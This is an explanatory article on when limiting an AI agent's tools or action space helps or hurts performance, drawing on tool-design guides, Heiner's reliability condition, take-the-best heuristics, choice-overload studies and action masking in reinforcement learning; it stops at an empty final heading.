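# When restricting an AI agent's action space improves performance and when it backfires

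## What an agent's action space is and how it can be restricted

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the situation, takes an action, sees the result and continues until it has an answer or runs out of time. The model itself only produces text. The agent does everything else, such as searching a database or sending an email, through tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs when the model calls them. An agent's action space is everything it can do at a given step. Developers decide how large that space is, and many believe that a small one makes an agent more reliable, but this depends on which actions they remove, which model they use and what the task is.

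The term "action space" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) sets out the standard formalism, in which an agent observes a state, picks an action from the set of available actions (the action space), receives a reward and moves to a new state. When researchers train language models this way, an "action" usually means one token (a word or piece of a word), so the action space is the model's whole vocabulary. For agents, it is more useful to treat each use of a tool as one action.

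### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone types "Book half an hour with Jane next week" into an office assistant that has three tools: `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies what a tool's definition contains under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The main parts are a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. For `create_event`, the arguments might be a title, start time, length and list of guests.

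The harness is the software between the model and the calendar. It offers the tools, runs the calls and manages the text the model sees. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the model sees a tool's definition and later the result, but never sees the code behind the tool or runs anything itself.

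The harness first sends the model the user's sentence and the three tool definitions. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names `list_users` and gives "Jane" as the argument. The harness runs that function, then sends the model a new request containing the original sentence, the model's call and the result. The result identifies Jane, so the model calls `list_events` to find a free half hour. After receiving that result, it calls `create_event` for Tuesday at ten. After the third result, the model's fourth reply is an ordinary sentence to the user, and because it contains no tool call, the loop ends.

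Past actions, tool descriptions and instructions all have to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Claude's programming interface keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to resend them at every turn, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). A tool therefore takes up room even if the model never calls it. Anthropic's *Tool search* puts the definitions of 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. Storing the unchanging part of a request for reuse cuts its price to a tenth of the usual rate, but the text still takes up room in the window.

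Even here, the model can make many mistakes, such as calling `create_event` without checking the calendars first, picking the wrong Jane, or misreading a time zone in the result.

### The claim and its two halves

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* warns that "more tools don't always lead to better outcomes" and recommends starting with a few tools aimed at specific, valuable workflows. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne of Microsoft Research use the title term to describe how adding an otherwise reasonable tool can lower an agent's performance on the whole task. Payne's team examined 1,470 MCP servers (packages of tools that others can plug into their agents) and found likely causes, including tools with near-identical names such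 as "search", "web_search" and "bing_search". The team did not measure how much worse agents perform when they have to use these servers.

Advice on how many tools to give an agent usually comes with advice on what each tool should do. Sam Partee, head of engineering at the tool vendor Arcade.dev, told an MCP conference in 2026 that builders should design tools around tasks rather than capabilities. *The Tool Abstraction Problem*, the Agentic AI Foundation's account of his talk, gives "Track this order and return a report" as an example of a task and "Get order ID" as an example of a capability. Anthropic's tool-writing guide applies the same idea to calendars and suggests replacing the three tools in the example above with a single `schedule_event`, which finds a free slot and books it.

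With `schedule_event`, the builder can follow both pieces of advice at once, ending up with fewer tools and with a tool shaped to the job. But the two can conflict. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) poses a choice between giving an agent one general-purpose tool and giving it fifty specialised ones. The general-purpose tool could be a command line (often called bash, after a common version), which runs any text command or script on a computer. The advice to use fewer tools is a reason to choose the command line, while the advice to use task-shaped tools is a reason to choose the fifty.

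### Four things a designer can restrict

The number of tools is the easiest part of an action space to count, but the number a system contains often differs from the number shown to its model. Barbaste and colleagues found built-in sets ranging from a single bash tool to more than a hundred tools. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, registers 69 tools and shows the model only those that suit the platform it is running on. Pi, a deliberately minimal coding agent, has seven and shows four by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 but loads only a core group at the start, and the model finds the rest by searching. OpenAI offers a setting that limits which tools the model may call but leaves every definition in the context, so the model has fewer tools to choose from but still has to process all the definitions.

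Breadth is the range of results an agent can bring about with its tools. A builder can narrow this range without removing a tool. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a refund function. If the program already knows which order the customer is asking about, it should fill in the order number itself instead of having the agent provide it. The agent still has its refund tool but can refund only that order. A builder can also widen the range. The Claude Code team wanted the agent to answer questions about Claude Code itself, so they built a helper agent that searches the documentation and returns the answer. Anthropic describes this as adding to the action space without adding a tool.

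The calendar request shows that counting an agent's tools can be a very misleading way to judge how restricted it is. An agent with only `schedule_event` can only book meetings. An agent with only a command line can book the meeting by writing a command that contacts the calendar server, but it could also delete the calendar, write to everyone in the address book or install new software. Both agents have one tool, yet their action spaces are close to opposite extremes in breadth. An experiment that "reduces the agent to a single tool" could therefore be testing a very narrow action space or a very broad one.

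Action spaces also differ in how much work each call performs. OpenAI advises builders to merge functions that the model always calls in sequence. This fixes the larger step in advance, but the model can also assemble one itself. *Agent Design Patterns*, a guide to building on Claude, describes an agent that must read a customer's profile, look up the orders and check the inventory. Calling the tools one at a time takes three round trips and puts every intermediate result in the context window. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the three tools as functions, and only the program's final output comes back. Larger steps give the model fewer opportunities to make mistakes, but also fewer chances to see a strange intermediate result and change course.

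Permission is separate from all of these. Visual Studio Code's *Use tools with agents*, the manual for a widely used code editor, distinguishes a tool's availability, which determines whether the agent can choose it, from approval, which determines whether a particular call runs without the user's confirmation. This matters for performance because the model can't choose a tool that the harness hides, whereas a call that the user refuses has already used up a step. Limiting permission can also reduce the number of tools, since the MCP standard lets a server list only those that the caller's credentials allow. Permission is harder to enforce on broader tools. A harness can easily hold back every call to a `send_email` tool until someone confirms it. If the agent sends its mail through the command line, the harness receives only a string of text, as it would for any other command, and has to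 work out what that string would do.

### Coverage, selection and execution

One piece of arithmetic helps to keep these effects apart:

success = coverage × selection accuracy × correct execution

Coverage is the share of tasks for which the available tools include what the task needs. Selection accuracy is how often the model picks the right tool when it is available. Correct execution is how often the model, after picking the right tool, fills in the arguments correctly, gets the call to run and uses the result properly. Each factor after the first is conditional on the one before it, so they can be multiplied without assuming they are independent.

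The formula leaves out cases where the agent succeeds by another route. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how agents discover tools, includes them by writing success as a product of three such probabilities plus a term G, which covers episodes in which the agent solves the task without building the tool. In the office example, Jane's free hours might appear in an email that the agent has already read. G is probably small for sets of narrow tools. The formula fits a command line less well, because a command line covers nearly everything a computer can do and there is often no single "right tool" to select. Most failures then fall under the third factor.

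Published measurements also tend to be per step, whereas the formula is per task. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines tool selection accuracy as an average over all steps of all tasks, with separate scores for correct arguments, for calls that run, and for recovery after a failed call. Per-step averages make an agent look more reliable than its task completion rate does. An agent that gets each call right 95% of the time completes 74% of tasks that need six calls, assuming that errors are independent and that it never recovers from one. Partee's talk cited benchmarks, which the account does not name, in which sequences of six or more calls fail more than half the time. On the same assumptions, a six-call sequence would fail that often if each call were about 89% reliable.

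In this invented example, removing tools raises selection accuracy but lowers coverage. An office assistant receives 1,000 requests. Its builder tests it with 40 tools, then the ten most used, then five. For simplicity, execution stays at 90% throughout.

| Tools shown | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Correct execution | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 80% | 90% | 706 |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 770 |
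| 5 | 70% | 98% | 90% | 617 |

The first cut leaves 80 requests without a usable tool, but the model chooses so much better among ten tools that the total still rises by 64. The second cut goes too far because a fifth of all requests lose their tool, while the model's choices can improve only a little more. This is over-restriction, the removal of an action that the task needs. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in tests of agents for IT operations. The model could not resolve ambiguity when its action space was too narrow, but its runs became more erratic and errors cascaded when the space was too broad.

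If execution stays the same, removing tools helps only when the product of coverage and selection accuracy rises. At 95% selection accuracy, the ten-tool list beats the full one if it covers more than about 82.5% of requests. Better selection can raise the success rate of a model that picks correctly 80% of the time by at most a quarter in relative terms. For a model that already picks correctly 98% of the time, the limit is about 2%, and a small loss of coverage would cancel that gain. The same pruning can therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one. The actual sizes of these factors have to be measured in experiments, especially those on tool shortlists.

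### Why an ideal chooser never loses from extra options

There is a simple argument that removing tools should never help at all. Write Q(s, a) for the result the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. The ideal agent takes whichever action has the highest Q, the rule that Yang and colleagues call acting greedily. Now let A′ be a smaller set of actions drawn from a larger set A. The best action in A′ also belongs to A, so

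max Q(s, a) over A′ ≤ max Q(s, a) over A.

The same goes for a whole task, because an ideal agent with the larger set can always ignore the extra tools and copy each step that an ideal agent with the smaller set would take.

If restriction improves a real agent, then, the gain must come from some way the agent falls short of this ideal. The obvious candidate is errors in choosing. A real model doesn't know Q, so it judges tools by their names and descriptions, and it may overrate any tool that is added. Suppose each distractor (a tool that resembles the right one but is wrong for the task) independently has a 1% chance of looking better than the right tool. The model then chooses correctly 90% of the time with ten distractors and 67% of the time with forty. The economist Ronald Heiner worked out when a fallible chooser gains from an additional action.

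The cost of reading the options is another departure, because the argument treats inspection as free and a model pays for it in tokens and in room for the actual work. The last is errors in carrying an action out. A model may sensibly decide to book the meeting from the command line and then garble the command, where `create_event` would have rejected a malformed date and let it try again. Taking away the command line forces the model onto the tool it handles better. (A truly ideal chooser would have allowed for its own clumsiness, so this is partly an error in choosing as well.)

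The argument covers only removing tools, but much of the advice about task-shaped tools is to replace them. For example, `schedule_event` wasn't among the original three calendar tools, and even an ideal chooser could gain from having it because it does in one call what previously took three. If an agent improves after such a swap, the shorter list may not be the reason. Finding out would require testing the agent with all four tools. Comparisons between coding agents have a similar problem. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares an agent that has dedicated file, search and web tools with one that must do the same work through bash. But the dedicated file tools also check that the agent has read a file before writing to it, and they run automatic diagnostics after an edit. Removing the tools removes those checks too, so the study treats its comparison as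 a test of the complete interface, not of the number of tools.

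## Why a smaller repertoire can do better: ecological rationality

An extra option never hurts an ideal chooser, which can always ignore it, but people are not ideal choosers. Psychologists and economists worked out many of the consequences decades before anyone built an agent from a language model. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied what happens when people ignore information, and Ronald Heiner studied what happens when they give up actions. Removing a tool from an agent's list reduces both the information the model has to read and the actions it can take.

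### Rules that fit their environment

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, started this line of work in the 1950s. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he tried to define rational behaviour in a way that accounted for the limits of the organism making the choice, and he left its environment to a sequel. He later compared the organism's limits and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors, because neither explains behaviour alone. Chess shows why the limits matter. Every position has a best move, but no person or computer can calculate it in a reasonable time, so a player needs a workable method instead. Simon's best-known proposal was satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard.

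Many economists read Simon differently, as saying that a limited chooser should still optimise, but should stop searching once the likely benefit no longer justifies the effort. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, object that finding this stopping point can take even more knowledge and computation than the original problem. Their group, the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition (ABC) in Berlin, studied simple rules and the environments where each one works. They judge a rule by how well it fits the structure of the environment where it is used, and call this fit ecological rationality.

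The recognition heuristic, their simplest case, is to pick the option you recognise when you recognise only one of two. It works for guessing which of two cities is larger, because people hear more about large cities. It would fail on a question where fame has nothing to do with the answer. In the right environment, a person who uses it can do worse by knowing more. Suppose someone compares pairs drawn from 100 cities. Recognition gives the right answer 80% of the time when only one name is familiar, other knowledge gives it 60% of the time when both are, and guessing gives it 50% of the time when neither is. A person who recognises all 100 cities can never use recognition and scores 60%, while a person who recognises 50 scores about 68%. The effect disappears if other knowledge is as good a guide as recognition.

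### Take-the-best on four cities

Take-the-best, the group's most studied rule, also decides between two objects. It uses cues, facts that tend to go along with the answer. A cue's validity is the fraction of pairs it gets right by itself, counting only pairs where the two objects differ on it. The user starts with the most valid cue. If only one object has it, the user picks that object and stops. If both or neither have it, the user moves to the next most valid cue, and guesses if the cues run out.

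*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives data for trying this out. The task is to judge which of two American cities has more homeless people per head. The cues are ordered from left to right, from most to least valid, starting with rent control at 0.90. A value of 1 points to more homelessness.

| City | Homeless per million | Rent control | Low vacancy rate | Warm climate | High unemployment | High poverty | Little public housing |
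|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10,526 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicago | 6,618 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New York | 5,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New Orleans | 2,671 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago doesn't, so the user stops after one cue and correctly picks Los Angeles. Chicago and New Orleans both lack rent control, so the user goes on to the vacancy rate and correctly picks Chicago. Los Angeles and New York match on five cues and differ only on public housing. Of the six possible pairs, the user gets only Chicago and New York wrong. New York has rent control and Chicago doesn't, so the user picks New York without checking the public housing cue, which favours Chicago.

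Getting five of the six pairs right took 12 of the 36 possible cue comparisons. Adding up each city's 1s takes all 36 and gives Los Angeles six points, New York five, Chicago four and New Orleans three. This ranking also wrongly places New York above Chicago, so the extra comparisons did not improve accuracy for these four cities.

### The comparison across twenty environments

Four cities are too few to prove much, but Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran a much larger comparison in 1999. They used 20 real data sets, each with between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues, on subjects including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to one part of a data set and then tested it on objects not used in the fitting.

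Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases and adds up the weighted cues. Dawes's rule counts the cues for and against without weighting them. Minimalist works like take-the-best but goes through the cues in random order. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Correct in fitting | Correct on new data | Cues used, on average |
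|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 73% | 69% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 69% | 65% | 2.2 |

Regression fit the original data best, as expected, because it used all the information and chose its weights to match. On new data, its score fell nine points and take-the-best's fell four, which put the simple rule three points ahead. That lead is modest, and Minimalist, which ignores just as much information as take-the-best, did worse than regression. Ignoring cues therefore helped only when the user knew which ones to keep, and that knowledge added six points.

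### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain results like this by splitting a method's expected error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method is on average, across all the samples that could have been used to set it up. Variance is how much its answers differ from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A rigid method usually has more bias because its assumptions are partly wrong. A flexible method has more variance because it follows the sample closely, including the accidents in it. Fitting those accidents as if they were patterns is called overfitting.

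Whether a rigid or a flexible method is better depends on how much data there is. If a rigid method is off by 3 on average and has a variance of 1, its expected squared error is 10 before noise. A flexible method with no bias and a variance of 16 has an error of 16. If four times as much data cuts each variance to a quarter, the rigid method's error only falls to 9.25, while the flexible method's falls to 4.

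The evidence fits this account. Take-the-best nearly always beat its rivals at comparing city sizes when the learning sample was small, according to Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005). Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage isolated the effect by varying only the order of the cues. They took the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and nine cues to population, and split the cities in half at random 100 times. They searched all 362,880 possible cue orders for the one that scored best on one half of the cities. On the other half, that order did worse than ordering the cues by validity, which ignores how the cues depend on each other. The search had fit chance patterns in the first half.

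Sometimes the method that uses less information is more accurate. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) uses the trade-off between bias and variance to argue against the traditional view of heuristics as second-best methods that save effort but sacrifice accuracy.

According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, take-the-best does well when each cue matters more than all the later ones put together, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Then no combination of weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one, and a weighted sum gives the same answers as take-the-best. Four of the 20 environments had this structure. Take-the-best also tends to beat simple counting when there are few cues relative to the number of objects. Counting does better when there are many cues, because the errors of many weak cues can offset one another.

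### Heiner's reliability condition

Take-the-best ignores some cues but can still choose either option. Removing a tool takes away an option, which is closer to the problem Heiner studied in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983). Heiner argued that people follow regular habits because they can't always tell what situation they are in, and so do better without some of the actions open to them. Economists usually explain predictable behaviour as the result of optimising, but he argued that a perfect optimiser would react to every small change in its surroundings and be very hard to predict.

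Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the reasoning in a few lines. Consider one action that an agent might add to its repertoire. Let p be the share of occasions on which the action is right, r the chance that the agent uses it on those occasions, and w the chance that the agent uses it when it is wrong. A right use gains g compared with what the agent would otherwise have done, and a wrong use loses l. On an average occasion, right uses bring p·r·g and wrong uses cost (1 − p)·w·l. The action is worth having if

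p·r·g − (1 − p)·w·l > 0,

which rearranges to

r/w > (l/g)·(1 − p)/p.

The left side measures how well the agent tells the right occasions for an action from the wrong ones. The right side is the minimum that the left side must reach, and it rises quickly as the action is useful less often. For an action that is right 5% of the time, with equal gain and loss, the minimum is 0.95/0.05 = 19.

Suppose the office assistant from the calendar example gets a tool for cancelling a whole series of meetings, and 50 requests in 1,000 call for it. The model uses the tool in 90% of those cases, or 45 times. It also uses it by mistake in 5% of the other 950, or about 48 times. The tool therefore does slightly more harm than good, even though the model seems fairly reliable. If the rate of mistaken use falls to 4%, there are 38 wrong uses and the tool is worth keeping.

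| Share of requests where the tool is right | Minimum r/w if l = g | Highest tolerable w when r = 90% | Highest tolerable w if l = 5g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 90% | 18% |
| 20% | 4 | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Assuming equal stakes probably favors a tool that cancels meetings too much, since a wrong cancellation does more harm than a right one does good. With a tool that searches an archive, a needless call wastes a few seconds, while a needed one may gain a lot. If the gain is 19 times the loss, a tool that is the right choice 5% of the time has a minimum of 1, so the model only has to do better than using it indiscriminately. Rarity alone is therefore a bad reason to remove a tool. For an ideal chooser, w is 0, so every useful action passes.

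The condition leaves out some things that matter for agents. Offering a tool uses up context, so the left side of the first inequality has to exceed some fixed amount to make up for this. The gain g also depends on what else is in the repertoire. If the agent can already cancel the series by deleting meetings one at a time, a dedicated tool adds little. The test also considers each action separately, though some actions only work together. A tool that opens a draft and a tool that sends it might each fail the test alone but pass it as a pair.

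Heiner argues more broadly that agents become less reliable as their surroundings become more uncertain, so fewer actions pass his reliability test and the repertoire shrinks. Agents drop the actions that help only in rare conditions. *Rule-governed behavior in evolution and human society* (Heiner, 1990) extends this argument to information, proposing that an imperfect chooser may do better with rules that fit recurrent situations, even if this means ignoring relevant facts that are freely available. His theory agrees with the ABC group's on this point.

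### When the better retreat is a general action

Dropping actions can leave an agent without a good response to some situations, as Langlois illustrates with a matching game. The environment makes one of three moves, and the agent scores 3 for answering with the same move and 0 otherwise. An agent that can't make the third move scores 0 whenever the environment makes it. This is an instance of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which an agent can keep results steady only if its responses are as varied as its environment. In tool lists, the same loss appears as lower coverage.

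Langlois then adds a fourth action, which scores 2 whatever the environment does. An agent that matches correctly with probability r averages 3r from the specialised actions, so it should use them if r is above two-thirds and the general action if r is below. An unreliable agent in this game therefore keeps one action that works in every situation, whereas Heiner's reasoning alone suggests it should keep a few familiar ones. Langlois says the agent loses flexibility in its actions but gains flexibility across situations.

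The game's fourth action is similar to a command line, and the other three are similar to specialised tools. A command line saves the model from picking among many tools, but a shell command can go wrong, whereas the fourth action can't. For a model that writes commands well, the command line may be close to Langlois's safe choice. For a weaker model, switching to the command line replaces mistakes in choosing a tool with mistakes in writing commands.

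In work with Thomas Miceli, Langlois also suggested that the general action could stand for checking what the situation is and then taking the matching action. If the right action is worth 3 and checking subtracts 0.3, an agent should check whenever it would otherwise guess right less than 90% of the time. An office assistant, for example, could check the calendar or ask the user which Jane they mean. A designer who worries about wrong choices can therefore add a way to check instead of removing options.

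### Choice overload in people

Discussions of long tool lists often borrow the idea of choice overload, which comes from experiments on consumers. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported the most famous ones in *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). In a Californian grocery shop, they set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or six. The large display stopped 60% of the people passing, and the small one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. In another experiment, students could write an optional essay for extra credit, and 74% of those offered six topics wrote one, compared with 60% of those offered 30.

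Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total. The average effect was practically zero, but results varied a great deal. Larger sets of options put people off in some experiments and attracted them in others.

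In a 2015 meta-analysis of 99 observations, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman examined when choice overload occurs. They found more overload when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult (for instance, because of time pressure), when people didn't know what they wanted, and when they mainly wanted to choose with little effort. The number of options by itself is a poor predictor of overload.

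This research supports short tool lists less than people sometimes assume. It measures outcomes such as buying, satisfaction and regret in choices that have no correct answer, such as which jam to buy. Models also don't get discouraged by a large selection, as shoppers can. How comparable the options are may matter for models too. Thirty tools with clearly different functions could easily cause less trouble than six near-duplicates, but this has to be tested on models.

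### Objections to the heuristics programme

Michael Dougherty, Ana Franco-Watkins and Rick Thomas argued in 2008 that take-the-best seems simple only because someone has already calculated the cue validities, and that people could hardly keep track of all the comparisons needed to calculate them. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Goldstein replied that people can learn a cue order from others or from experience, and that a rough order is good enough. Their reply is reasonable, but the six-point gap between take-the-best and Minimalist means that the order can't be too rough. The simplicity of a short tool list also depends on earlier work, because someone has to know which tools to keep.

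Others doubt that people use take-the-best. When Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks made participants pay for each cue in a 2003 study, many kept buying cues after finding one that was enough to decide under the rule. The ABC group replies that people adapt their rule to the task. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had participants judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more frequent when the feedback followed that rule, and less frequent when it followed a weighted sum. This partly answers a related worry, that a person with several heuristics still has to choose the right one, but the participants needed feedback to learn which rule fitted.

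The most serious objection is to the claim that ignoring information can be better than using it. Ordinary regression is easy to beat when data are scarce. In the homelessness test, the researchers had also reduced five of the six cues to 0 or 1, which removed detail that regression could have used. A Bayesian network that estimated how the cues depend on each other beat take-the-best on new data by about three percentage points, averaged over the 20 problems, although it took days of computing time.

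In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best and simple counting are limiting cases of Bayesian models, reached when the prior assumptions become infinitely strong. Ordinary regression is at the opposite end of the range. In all their simulations, the best models were between the two ends and gave doubtful information less weight without discarding it.

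Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, answer that such analyses cover only a few basic heuristics in simple settings and assume that all possible states and outcomes are known. A kitchen robot, for example, can't list in advance everything that might happen. This is a fair limit on the proof, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that discarding information itself produces the benefit. The result by Parpart and colleagues suggests that, instead of deleting a rarely useful tool, a harness can leave it off the starting list but let the model search for it, as Claude Code does.

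### What carries over to language models

Heiner's condition carries over to AI agents most easily, because it assumes nothing about human psychology. It holds for any chooser that makes mistakes, and a builder can estimate most of it from test runs by counting how often tasks need a tool, how often the model calls it then, and how often the model calls it when it shouldn't. Gains and losses are harder to estimate, and the builder may have to run the same tasks with and without the tool. The estimates also apply only to the model tested. Bookstaber and Langsam, two early critics of Heiner discussed by Langlois, argued that even p depends partly on the agent's abilities. For example, a command line is the right choice more often for a model that is good at writing commands.

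Some recent agents use ecological rationality directly, though their designers didn't test shorter tool lists. For *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025) built agents that do household chores in a simulation alongside a human and other agents they have never worked with. The teammates can't communicate, so each agent predicts what the others will do next using fast-and-frugal trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions that can end at any step. Leo Breiman and colleagues designed a similar tree for heart-attack patients. A doctor asks at most three questions, about blood pressure, age and heart rhythm, and the answers sort patients by risk more accurately than some complex statistical methods do.

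In the household agents, each tree covers one action, such as picking up a book, and the initial trees came from only 1,000 records of behaviour. Dodampegama and Sridharan built the trees to produce few false positives, which keeps Heiner's w low. A language model, GPT-4o mini, only predicts the next chore, and a logic program makes the plans. Agents that combined prior knowledge with the trees did much better than agents with only one of the two.

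Fu and Sridharan's agent deals with requests such as "place a fruit on the table" in a kitchen with apples, oranges and bananas. A logic program first rules out objects that can't be involved. The agent then scores the rest on similarity in meaning, what has come up in the current session and the user's habits. It acts if the best candidate is far enough ahead and otherwise asks the user. Asking corresponds to the paid check in Langlois and Miceli's model. Fu and Sridharan report that the agent consistently outperformed baselines built on language models, and that removing parts of the design made it worse. But the agent also had a logic program and a structured record of each user's habits, so its lead is weak evidence about the effect of simplicity alone.

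Their theoretical argument is also weaker than their results. They argue that having so many adjustable parameters makes modern AI models overfit. Classical bias-variance theory suggests this, but very large neural networks often do well on new data. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that error on new data can rise as a model grows and then fall again once the model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

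Bias and variance don't explain why a trained language model picks badly from a long tool list either. Take-the-best beat regression because regression had estimated too many weights from too little data. A language model estimates no new weights when it is given 40 tool definitions instead of ten. If it chooses worse, there is another cause, perhaps the similarity of the descriptions or the amount of text.

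The person who designs the list risks overfitting it to the test tasks. Ten optional tools can make 1,024 different toolsets. Suppose a builder tries them all on 20 test tasks, and each would complete 70% of tasks in the long run. If the scores were independent, about eight toolsets would complete at least 19 of the 20 by luck. A builder who ships one of those expects a 95% success rate and gets 70%. Similarly, the best order of cues for one half of the German cities turned out to be a poor order for the other half.

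## Removing invalid actions and repairing tools after failures

The safest restriction removes actions that can't succeed. An agent loses nothing when it can no longer try to buy an item it can't afford or make an illegal chess move. Under Heiner's reliability condition, such an action is never right, so no amount of skill in choosing could justify keeping it. Researchers who train game-playing agents have long removed invalid actions, a technique they call action masking.

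### Action masking in game-playing agents

These agents start with no knowledge of the game and learn by trial and error. They choose from one fixed list of actions, even though most of the list may be invalid at any moment. For the strategy game Dota 2, the list has 1,837,080 entries. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) use an example agent with four actions to explain how a mask works.

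A neural network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

If all four scores are 1, each action has a probability of 25%. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax step. The probability of the third action then falls to practically zero, and the other three rise to about 33% each.

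The mask also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Training then adjusts the four scores in these proportions:

| | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The agent learns nothing about an invalid action while it is masked. Huang and Ontañón proved that the training adjustments are still correct for an agent that acts with the mask on, because the mask either keeps a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant.

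Huang and Ontañón then tested masking in a simple strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. For each command, the agent must name the map square of the unit it wants to move, and usually only two squares are valid. A random guess is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but about 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. The usual alternative to masking is to penalise the agent for invalid moves. They tried four penalty sizes, including zero. The table shows average rewards over four training runs.

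| Map | Best penalty setting | Masking | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, most of the penalised agents learned to stop giving invalid commands but never learned to harvest. The masked agents had far fewer actions to try, so they found their first reward within the first 0.1% of training. On the 10×10 map, the penalised agents took between 1.6% and 3.4% of training to find theirs.

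A drawback of training with a mask is that the agent never has to learn which squares are invalid. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, the agents picked an invalid square between 64 and 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps (last column).

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer explanation of why training without a mask fails. Training lowers an action's score in situations where the action is invalid. Because the network uses the same parameters for every situation, the score also falls in situations the agent hasn't reached yet, including some where the action would be valid. When the agent reaches those situations, it hardly ever tries the action. The paper's remedy is to train the network to predict which actions are valid, so that the finished agent can work without a mask.

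### Removing actions that might have been useful

Game designers often go further and delete valid actions that seem unnecessary. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) tested such deletions in several video games, again with agents that learned from scratch.

In StarCraft II, removing all actions except those needed for each of four small tasks helped agents get better at producing soldiers and learn to gather resources faster, but it made no difference in two simpler tasks. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, agents learned more slowly when they could walk backward, possibly because random steps backward undo random steps forward.

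The result was the opposite in Doom. Moving forward, turning left and attacking are enough to complete the tasks, but agents did better with more buttons in the harder scenarios. In the Atari racing game Enduro, agents with all 18 joystick actions even did better than agents with only the nine the game uses, although the other nine had no new effects in the game.

Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions, then adding others back once the agent can learn. This resembles the advice to give language-model agents a few tools at first, but the reason is different. A game-playing agent has to discover what each button does by trial, so every extra button increases the experience it needs, whereas a language model can read what a tool does in its description.

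A larger action space can still be harder to learn when researchers train a language model further by reinforcement learning, but it can also end up more useful. In *Act More, Decide Less* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the model could choose a sequence of several actions at each turn, which made its action space much larger. With ordinary training, it either went back to single actions or committed to sequences that were too long. Once the training included examples of where a sequence should end, the model succeeded more often than the strongest competing method in every setting.

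### Impossible actions by language models

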